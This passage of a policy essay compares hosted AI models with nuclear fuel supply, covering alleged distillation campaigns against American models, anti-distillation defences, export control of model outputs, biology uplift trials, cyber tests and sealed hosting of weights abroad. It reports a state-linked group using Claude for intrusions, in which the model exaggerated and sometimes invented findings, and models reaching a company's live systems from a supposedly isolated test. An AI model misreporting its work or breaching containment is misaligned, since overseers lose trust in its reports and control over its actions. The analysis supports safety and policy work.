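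On September 30, OpenAI made its own allegation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described a July attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users made 16,000 requests, not all of them successful. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

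The evidence makes it likely that K3's training data included text generated by American models. It doesn't settle whether Fable was one of them, and nobody has published a measurement of how much worse K3 would have been without that text.

### How much text was it?

The number of exchanges and the training data of a leading model are both enormous. A rough comparison assumes that an average answer contains 2,000 tokens, or around 1,500 words, and that a pre-training corpus contains 20 trillion tokens, a figure Huang used as an example when describing Moonshot's methods. The exchange counts below come from Anthropic's two reports.

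| Company and period | Reported exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 per answer | Share of a 20-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.0015% |
| Moonshot, before February 2026 | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.03% |
| MiniMax, before February 2026 | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.13% |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.004% |
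| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.12% |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 46 billion | 0.23% |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.5% |

The answer length is the weakest assumption. Many of these exchanges were programming tasks with long worked answers, and at 10,000 tokens each Alibaba's total would be 1.5 trillion, or 7.5% of the corpus. The usable total could also be lower, because developers discard bad answers and some exchanges only graded or cleaned existing data. Either way, the answers could not replace pre-training, because every company in the table still needed a model that had learned language, programming and general knowledge from somewhere else.

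At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 302 billion tokens of answers would cost about $7.5 million, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to build a leading system from scratch.

### Why a few good answers can matter

Developers need far less data for post-training than for pre-training. A pre-trained model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, good and bad, but doesn't reliably use the best of it. A few thousand worked solutions can train it to break a problem into steps, check its work and start again after a mistake.

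In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The fine-tuned model solved 15 of 30 problems from a hard mathematics competition, up from 8. The training took under half an hour on 16 H100 chips.

DeepSeek did something similar on a larger scale in its 2025 paper on R1, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. This student model solved 72.6% of the same competition's problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. It came this close with far fewer examples than Alibaba allegedly collected from Claude. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, solved only 47%. But mathematics has clear answers that are easy to check, and a score on one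 competition is weak evidence of how well a student model would handle a long software project.

Distilled answers can also make reinforcement learning work on tasks the student model would otherwise almost always fail. Suppose the student tries each problem 16 times. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the student has a 0.2% chance of getting any reward on a given problem. If training on a small set of distilled answers raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 20, the chance of getting any reward rises to 56%, and the student can then improve through its own practice.

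A teacher can contribute to reinforcement learning without writing examples at all. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking guide, and that other campaigns collected tasks for models to practise on. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so the table understates what such exchanges could be worth. (Asking a model how to build better training software is another way to learn from it, which Anthropic says Alibaba also did.)

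Some observers think the companies exaggerate. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distilled data matters most in fine-tuning and in the stage just before it, where it seeds reasoning habits. Lambert doubts it has had a substantial effect through reinforcement learning, because Anthropic reported very few samples for that purpose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the benefits very uneven. They can be large for a skill a developer has no training process for, but most distillation is ordinary work, such as cleaning up existing data.

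### What the student must already have

Imitation did much less for earlier models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The resulting models copied ChatGPT's confident style but closed little of the gap in knowledge and ability. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data, which hardly helped.

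The 2025 results probably differ because the open base models contained more knowledge and the teachers' answers included long reasoning, whereas ChatGPT's answers had mostly been short. A student model still can't learn to use knowledge it doesn't have.

Good base models are now free to download, so a small team can distil a narrow skill into one on a few rented chips. Building a rival to the leading models takes much more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found that MiniMax and Zhipu still used more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so learning from others had not removed their need to find out what works. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation could preserve selected skills in cheaper models, but couldn't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced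 chips. Kratsios's account of K3 fits this, since he also alleged that Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia servers and used similar hardware in Thailand.

Anthropic maintains that distillation nonetheless makes a real difference. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the Chinese companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but accepted that Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. In September Anthropic added that its own research had found significant gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also found that a student model could become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even when the exchanges hardly mentioned those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with nearly everything. The student model doesn't acquire the teacher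 model's safeguards along with these abilities. The public experiments make these results plausible, but Anthropic hasn't released the figures others would need to compare them.

### What defences cost honest customers

The simplest defence is to show customers less. Leading providers hide their models' full reasoning and show at most a summary. This withholds some of the best material for training a copy, but also makes it harder for honest programmers to find out why a model made a mistake. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation, which restricts some legitimate software too.

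Both companies report large improvements. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic said in October its new measures had cut distillers' data harvest by 90% to 99%, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% of attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra.

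A 99% reduction in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment. The quality of the remaining exchanges therefore matters more than the size of the reduction, and answers without the reasoning behind them are less useful for training a student model. Honest customers might still notice the false alarms. If the 0.1% rate applies per request, a company that sends a million harmless requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked.

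Providers can also make their answers less useful for training when they suspect a customer of distillation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that lets the teacher model reason normally and then rewrites its reasoning to make it worse for training. Student models that were already fairly capable scored lower after training on the rewritten reasoning. Asking the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning in one step barely worked, leaving students within 3% of their usual accuracy, so the provider has to run the extra rewriting step.

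Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, avoid most of that drawback by changing the model's internal calculations as it answers a suspicious request. This changes the style of the text so that a student model learns less from it, while most answers stay correct. The provider can switch styles between requests so that the student has no stable pattern to learn.

How well these defences would work in practice is uncertain. The student models in the trace-rewriting test had 4 and 8 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of K3's size. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) found that the same defence can look strong or weak depending on how many queries and how many different prompts the researchers allow the attacker.

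The American security agencies recommend this approach when AI companies suspect malicious distillation, advising them to alter their responses subtly. If the suspicion is wrong, this seems to treat the customer worse than refusing would, because a programmer who is refused knows to appeal or go elsewhere, while one who gets a subtly worse answer may build on it. Changing only the style of an answer does less harm than changing its substance, provided "most answers correct" is good enough for the customer's work.

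One provider's defences can also push copying onto another provider. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. In October, after Anthropic tightened its protections, anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cautioned that nobody had published logs or training data to support the claim.

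### How far this departs from reactor fuel

The risk that a customer will rebuild a hosted model grows with the number of answers it buys and the skill of its engineers. Nuclear fuel doesn't carry this risk, because a buyer won't learn more about enrichment by ordering more fuel or hiring better engineers to study it. Most AI customers can't turn answers into a competitive general-purpose model. The few that can are AI developers with their own chips and researchers, including the foreign rivals that governments most want to hold back.

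So the condition that the service must not pass on the technology is met for a model's weights but only partly for its abilities. Distillation doesn't reveal how the teacher's developers chose their data or ran their experiments, and the student learns only from the version of the teacher that answered. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Unlike a country with its own centrifuges, which no longer needs anyone else's fuel, a distiller that wants to keep up has to come back for each new model, and the provider gets another chance to refuse it.

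## When is a model's output itself the dangerous thing?

Nuclear suppliers can sell reactor fuel because a buyer can't make a bomb from it without enriching it further. Much of a hosted model's output is also harmless on its own, but some is dangerous without any further work. An answer may contain weapons information that governments already restrict. An AI agent may break into a computer network while its weights stay in the provider's data centre. A model that does AI research for a customer may supply some of the know-how its provider meant to keep.

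### Weapons information written by a model

American export law restricts technical information based on its content. The arms-export rules cover "technical data", which is information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a military item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that these rules and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply equally whether an engineer or a model wrote the text.

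The article describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. A former State Department analyst of military items helped assess the answers. The institute asked plain questions and didn't try to get around any safeguards, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute didn't build anything from the answers, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

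If a model's answer is export-controlled, someone must be its exporter. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. A user in Beijing can't be the exporter, because that user is the recipient. According to Just Security, the provider is the most defensible choice, since it decides who gets an account and what its filters block. The definition fits the provider awkwardly, however, because the provider, unlike an engineer who emails a drawing abroad, doesn't know what an answer contains until the model writes it.

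A provider could owe a civil penalty for an answer that a customer tricked its model into giving, even if no employee saw it. Civil penalties for an unlicensed export don't depend on knowledge, whereas the rule against helping certain weapons programmes applies only to a company that knows it is helping.

Both sets of rules exempt public information, which covers a lot of what models write, since they learned much of it from public text. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a model combines scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published. Just Security contends that the exemption does not cover new information, and that a private answer to one customer isn't publication. But the law firm Steptoe, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), thought BIS would be going well beyond its existing guidance if it controlled a compilation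 that a person could have put together from the same sources.

Steptoe also questioned whether models could produce anything new. That doubt was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that models do original security research. Nuclear law offers a precedent for the stricter view, since the Department of Energy may require authorisation for an expert's unpublished analysis of public documents.

Even if the rules were clear, a provider would struggle to apply them to each answer. Classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on who receives it and where. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. The provider often doesn't know the user's nationality or location.

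The problem is easier to manage inside an AI company, where foreign employees may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards. The company knows who they are and can log what they ask. Universities and defence contractors already handle controlled information this way, under technology control plans.

### From an answer to a working pathogen

A correct answer about a dangerous subject may still leave most of the work undone. Researchers study this by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The most careful experiments have been in biology.

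Models do very well on written tests. The evaluation group METR (2026) noted that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. People get less out of the models than these scores suggest. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on a virology test, novices using models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61%. The novices may have scored lower than the recent models partly because they used older models.

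Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and set them five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the day, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models ran without their safety filters, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used the models.

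Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with models than without. In an analysis planned after the trial, which pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

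The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For untrained people using mid-2025 models, it makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

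Governments can learn much less from the trial about the models of late 2026. Participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last weeks and never had anything newer. On one task the models often gave wrong technical details, which better models would presumably get right. Better answers would help less with manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. So uplift for novices has probably grown since 2025, but this trial can't show by how much. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

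The trial also left out trained biologists, who are better at spotting a wrong answer and asking the right follow-up question. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may depend on the user's expertise and may be much larger for digital work than for physical work. In one study it cites, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet.

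The danger depends heavily on the size of the uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The 2025 results make a fivefold uplift improbable for the models tested, but a government would need a new trial to know whether it is still improbable.

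In biology, then, laboratory work is somewhat like enrichment, because it is needed to turn the supplier's product into a weapon. It is a weaker barrier, because universities teach laboratory skills to anyone who enrols, whereas suppliers guard centrifuge designs.

### When the model carries out the attack

A cyberattack doesn't need a laboratory, and a model with access to the right software can carry one out. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

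Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the operators had to check its results. These details come from Anthropic, which was the only company able to see the accounts.

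The group didn't need Claude's weights for any of this. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but its country restrictions evidently didn't keep the group out. Each task also looked legitimate on its own, so a filter that examined one request at a time had little evidence of misuse.

Hosting the model helped Anthropic stop the campaign. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But banning accounts doesn't retrieve stolen data, and Anthropic found signs that the group had already given other teams its access to some victims' networks.

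The attackers mostly relied on freely available tools and familiar weaknesses. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concluded in August that AI makes existing gaps easier to exploit at scale but does not yet create a way into networks with sound basic security. Tests published in December weaken the second claim.

### The Zero Energy tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, experts spent five months designing, building and securing it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network without human help. The table combines run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI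 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

After twelve successes in twelve runs, the model's true success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%, but it could be below 100%. At a rate of 78%, the model would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

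The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that ordinary customers face.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials.
- One set of standard Windows protections was off, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
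- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most companies.

AISI also thought that more money, better tools or a human guide could have improved the results. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the results a significant step up, but cautioned that they don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or escape a capable security team.

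Progress has been quick. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier, weakly defended test network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

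The most important detail for a hosted model is that the safeguards were off. GPT-6.2 Astra already has the ability a customer would need for an attack, and OpenAI's filters and monitoring are the only barriers to using it that way. A buyer of reactor fuel, by contrast, lacks the machine that would make the fuel dangerous.

Monitoring usage won't easily catch such an attack either. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, about one four-thousandth of the roughly 302 billion that Alibaba allegedly collected from Claude in three months. A limit strict enough to flag a single attack would also flag many ordinary programming teams. A provider also has to act faster, because in the ten days Anthropic spent mapping the 2025 campaign, GPT-6.2 Astra could have completed about 15 median runs one after another.

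A model can also cause harm without any customer. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several of its models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated when they reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and reject the idea that the models had "gone rogue". Nobody stole any weights, so a security policy designed only to stop theft would not have prevented the incident.

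### Doing AI research for a customer

American rules restrict advice on uranium enrichment because an adviser can pass on the know-how that suppliers withhold. A hosted model can advise a customer on training other models, and it can also write and run the training code. The customer then gets the results of the know-how without necessarily learning it, as if the supplier's engineers had come to run an enrichment plant.

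Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, tested part of this ability. In 12 runs on four papers, their agent matched all 158 results recorded as targets. Repeated runs differed in how closely the numbers agreed with the paper and in how the agent divided a paper's claims into targets, so the perfect score may overstate the agent's ability, and four papers are a small sample.

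Replicating a paper is demanding because papers leave out details that a researcher has to work out by experiment. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) therefore built a large set of replication tasks and used it to train Faraday, an "AI Scientist" with 27 billion parameters, about 1% as many as Kimi K3. Faraday calls on coding agents as tools, so a small model can direct the research while other agents write the code.

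Filling in missing details is part of the practical experience that Iraq's centrifuge engineers lacked. An agent that reproduces a published paper supplies that kind of skill, but a leading developer's unpublished methods are still out of reach unless the agent can rediscover them, which takes a lot of chips at full scale. Neither study measures how much of the AI companies' own research is now done by models, so both are better evidence of what a customer could delegate than of how much the companies already have.

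The same help could undermine controls on specialised models. Some biological AI tools can design proteins or predict their structure, and a developer may offer a sensitive one only to approved scientists. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) warns that coding agents could help people get around such safeguards by modifying a tool or building their own. In October 2026 AISI tested whether leading agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information, because this affects how well restricted access works. A developer that withholds a tool's weights but publishes its methods may be relying on the tool being hard to rebuild, and another company's hosted model could make rebuilding it easier.

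Export law barely addresses this kind of help. Steptoe found in 2024 that no entry on the control list broadly covered general-purpose AI software, and the later entry for closed weights never took practical effect. An American model's help with a foreign team's training code, unlike advice on centrifuges, apparently needs no government permission unless the customer is blacklisted or another restriction applies, such as the one on weapons programmes.

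### Controlling subjects or controlling access

A government worried about these outputs could restrict particular subjects for all users, or restrict who can use the most capable models. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do both for biology, blocking suspicious questions and vetting people who want more advanced abilities. Dawn Bloxwich, who leads a Google DeepMind team that investigates suspicious activity, pointed out that the information behind a bioweapon also helps scientists make a vaccine. A complete ban on the subject would therefore stop useful research.

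The main advantage of restricting subjects is that most customers are unaffected. In June 2026, for example, a narrower order could have required Anthropic to block certain security work until the company fixed its filter. Just Security recommends a similar approach, with strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest. It accepts that no provider can block every controlled answer, and cites research in which professional testers got past safety defences more than 70% of the time.

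Developers can also restrict a subject earlier, by removing it from the training data. AISI found this effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but warned that fine-tuning might undo it. The restriction might last longer in a hosted model, because the provider can refuse to run the fine-tuning. This method would not suit cybersecurity, though, because a model trained without material on software flaws couldn't help anyone repair them.

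If access to the whole model is restricted, nobody has to list the dangers in advance. Restricting access also works better where a harmful request looks just like an innocent one, provided the vetting is good. But it shuts out many harmless users, including defenders. It also depends on keeping the wrong people from getting accounts, which Anthropic failed to do in 2025.

The better choice seems to depend on the danger. Restricting a subject suits weapons design and the riskiest parts of biology, where few customers have a legitimate need for help and a provider can make exceptions for approved scientists. It works less well in cybersecurity, where it makes more sense to reserve the strongest abilities for vetted users and leave access to the rest of the model open.

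Help with AI research is the hardest output to control, whether by filtering subjects or by refusing customers. A request to speed up a training program looks like ordinary programming, so a subject filter would block much normal work. A provider could refuse known rivals, but a determined one might buy access through another company. Controls on chips are probably more effective here, since a customer with good advice still needs computing power to use it.

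Both kinds of control lose much of their value once anyone can download a comparable model. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. In July, Kimi K3 completed the attack on AISI's weakly defended test network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. According to Fakti.bg, British authorities have warned that in 2027 open-weight models may match the abilities seen in the Zero Energy tests. That may give defenders only about a year to strengthen their networks before attackers can run such a model without any provider monitoring its use.

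## What changes when the weights run abroad in a sealed system?

A provider can run its weights in another country inside a sealed system, which the host can use but not open, to try to stop anyone there from copying them. The host gets more than it would from a service run elsewhere, because the machines are on its territory, but it doesn't get a copy of the model. Nuclear suppliers already install enrichment plants on similar terms.

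### Black-box centrifuges

The largest enrichment plant in the United States, at Eunice in New Mexico, uses European centrifuges. Urenco, which owns the plant, puts its capacity at 4.6 million separative work units a year, about a third of what American utilities bought in 2025. McGoldrick's *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* describes the centrifuges as "black-boxed", meaning that the United States hosts the plant but doesn't receive the sensitive technology.

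The centrifuges come from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco and the French company Orano own equally. The Carnegie Endowment explained in 2013 that ETC controls the classified know-how for designing and making Urenco's machines. France joined the arrangement through the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Cardiff Agreement* (2005). Orano's predecessor, Areva, gained the right to buy as many centrifuges as it certified it needed, but owning half of ETC does not entitle it to see classified information. French plants that use the machines must stay under international safeguards. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands must all agree before ETC's technology goes to any other country.

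The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America and the Four Governments* (2012) shows how such a system controls access. It covers further American plants with these centrifuges, such as the one Areva planned in Idaho but never built, while Eunice stays under a 1992 agreement. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance from their own government and approval from either the American regulator or the agency that acts for the four European governments. The United States must put each plant on the list of sites open to international inspectors. The restrictions last as long as the technology remains in the country, even if the treaty ends.

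The treaty also covers information going back to the supplier. A working plant generates data about its centrifuges, and American law classifies some of it. The supplier therefore writes a guide to the data it expects, based on its plants elsewhere. An American citizen approved by the regulator compares outgoing data with the guide, and the regulator later audits a sample. Anything that looks new stays in the United States while the governments discuss it.

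The supplier's own staff can still be a weak point. Employees of Enrichment Technology US work at the Eunice plant as contractors. NRC's *2019 Fuel Cycle Facilities* describes how one of them deliberately put a classified component in the lunchbox of a colleague, who unknowingly took it home and found it the next morning. New equipment also raises security questions. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* lists a closed meeting with Urenco in May 2026 about information security during a proposed technology upgrade at the plant.

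The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) still advise supplying enrichment plants as black boxes, but allow suppliers to share what regulators need for safe installation and operation. Suppliers should also make sure the recipient's security is at least as good as their own. Partners in a joint enrichment company may agree to share the technology among themselves.

This record is encouraging, but the test has been fairly easy. The recipients McGoldrick lists already had enrichment or reprocessing technology, and the United States and France had little reason to steal a centrifuge design from their allies. China, a harder case, received Russian centrifuges on black-box terms and has since built its own. It is not publicly known whether the Russian machines helped.

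A black box for AI also has to be much harder to open than one for centrifuges, because a breach gives away more. Someone who opens a centrifuge still has to learn how to manufacture thousands of them, while someone who extracts a model's weights has a working copy immediately.

### Three ways to host a closed model abroad

A provider can run the model in a foreign data centre itself or through a contractor. Under the plan announced in May 2025 for Stargate UAE, a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 builds the site and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

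The provider can also give a copy of the weights to a cloud company. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, Amazon runs Claude in accounts that Anthropic can't enter. In a sovereign cloud, the operator also promises that local staff and local law will govern the customer's data. In September 2025 OpenAI and SAP announced such a service for the German public sector. It was to run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's technology in German data centres.

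Some customers want to run the model on their own premises. In 2025 Google began offering Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, servers that a customer can install on site and, in one version, run without an internet connection. The table shows who typically controls what in each case, though contracts vary.

| | Provider's site abroad | Partner's or sovereign cloud | Customer's isolated machines |
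|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the hardware? | The provider or its contractor, under the host country's laws | The cloud company | The customer |
| Who controls the key to the weights? | The provider | The provider or the cloud company | The provider, until it delivers the key to the sealed hardware |
| Who holds the logs? | The provider | The cloud company, and the provider if the contract allows | The customer |
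| Who can switch the model off? | The provider, or the host government by seizing the site | The cloud company, or the provider by withholding the key or ending the contract | The customer, or the provider when a key expires |

Sovereign cloud providers often advertise that customers hold their own encryption keys. These keys usually protect the customer's data but don't unlock the model. A German ministry could therefore stop an American company from reading its files and still depend on that company for permission to run the model.

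### How encrypted execution works

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Encrypted execution, which the industry calls confidential computing, keeps the decrypted weights inside an area of the hardware that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Before releasing the key, the provider asks for attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. In outline, it works like this:

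1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file abroad. The file is useless without the key.
2. When the host's machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
3. The provider sends the machine a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old statement.
4. The hardware creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It then signs the hash, the random number and the temporary public key with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
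5. The provider checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches software it has approved.
6. The provider encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the protected area has the private key needed to open it.
7. The hardware decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

The signed statement in the fourth step is

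statement = Sign(chip's secret key; hash of software, random number, temporary public key)

If the host has added a line of code that copies the weights to a disk, the hash will not match and the provider will not send the key. A large model needs many chips, so each chip has to pass this check, and the connections between them need protection too.

The same method can protect the customer's prompts. If the customer can also check the hash, it can confirm that the software doesn't send them back to the provider. Nvidia has promoted its hardware for Google's on-premises service as protecting both the customer's prompts and Google's model.

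Even when attestation works perfectly, it only identifies the software. It doesn't show that the software is free of flaws, so an approved program with a bug might still leak the weights. It also doesn't show where the machine is. A server moved from Abu Dhabi to another country could produce the same valid statement, and the provider would need a separate way to check its location to detect the move.

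A machine with no internet connection can't fetch a key each time it starts, so the provider has to deliver one in advance, perhaps inside a tamper-resistant device. The provider can make the key expire, but then the sealed hardware needs a clock that the customer can't turn back.

### What physical possession still puts at risk

An AI company can protect weights in its own data centre by limiting how fast data can leave. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than seven months. This does not help once the host has the encrypted file, because the host then needs only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long.

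Someone who owns the machine can also attack it in ways a remote hacker can't. They can measure its electricity use, disturb its power supply, tap the connections between its parts, or take a chip apart in a laboratory. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, and showed this could also undermine Nvidia's protections for AI chips.

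An attacker with such a key can forge the statement in the fourth step. The provider would then send its own key to an ordinary machine, believing the machine was sealed. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against physical attacks of this kind, but these are the attacks that matter most when the provider doesn't fully trust a foreign host.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 kinds of attack, including technical methods and bribery of staff. It recommends both encrypted execution and keeping weights in a few closely monitored places. Hosting abroad makes the second recommendation harder to follow, since every new site is another place to guard.

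A host government is especially hard to defend against because it has legal power over the building and can take its time. Only the highest of RAND's five security levels is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. Belfield expects that companies will need help from intelligence and security agencies to reach the top levels.

Chips therefore need physical protection as well as encryption. A provider could put the servers in a locked room with its own guards, add sensors that erase the keys if someone opens a case, and inspect the machines regularly. Belfield suggests that inspectors of large data centres could check for tampering with features such as secure enclaves, the protected areas used for encrypted execution. This would make an AI site more like Eunice, where security depends on guards and vetted staff as well as equipment.

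### The Diffusion Rule's storage conditions

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed the most advanced closed weights to be stored outside the United States only under "stringent security conditions", with safeguards aimed especially at countries where the risk of diversion was high. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to review each licence application according to the destination's sensitivity, the model's performance and the security requirements the recipient accepted. Even the rule's exceptions for trusted companies and low-risk countries required specific security measures.

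BIS warned that any export of advanced weights increases the risk of theft, even when the recipient is trusted and the country is an ally with strong export controls. It considered this risk greatest for the newest models and wanted each generation to spread in stages, so that officials could understand the dangers and developers could improve the safeguards before wider distribution.

That reasoning would support keeping a new model at home for some months before sending sealed copies abroad, so that the provider would lose less of its lead in a theft. BIS has withdrawn the rule, so the security of American weights abroad depends mainly on companies' policies and contracts.

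### Assurance for the host, less control for the provider

A sealed copy could give a host more time before it loses access to a model. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours. A customer running the model on isolated machines could have kept using it until its key expired, unless the contract or the law required the customer to stop.

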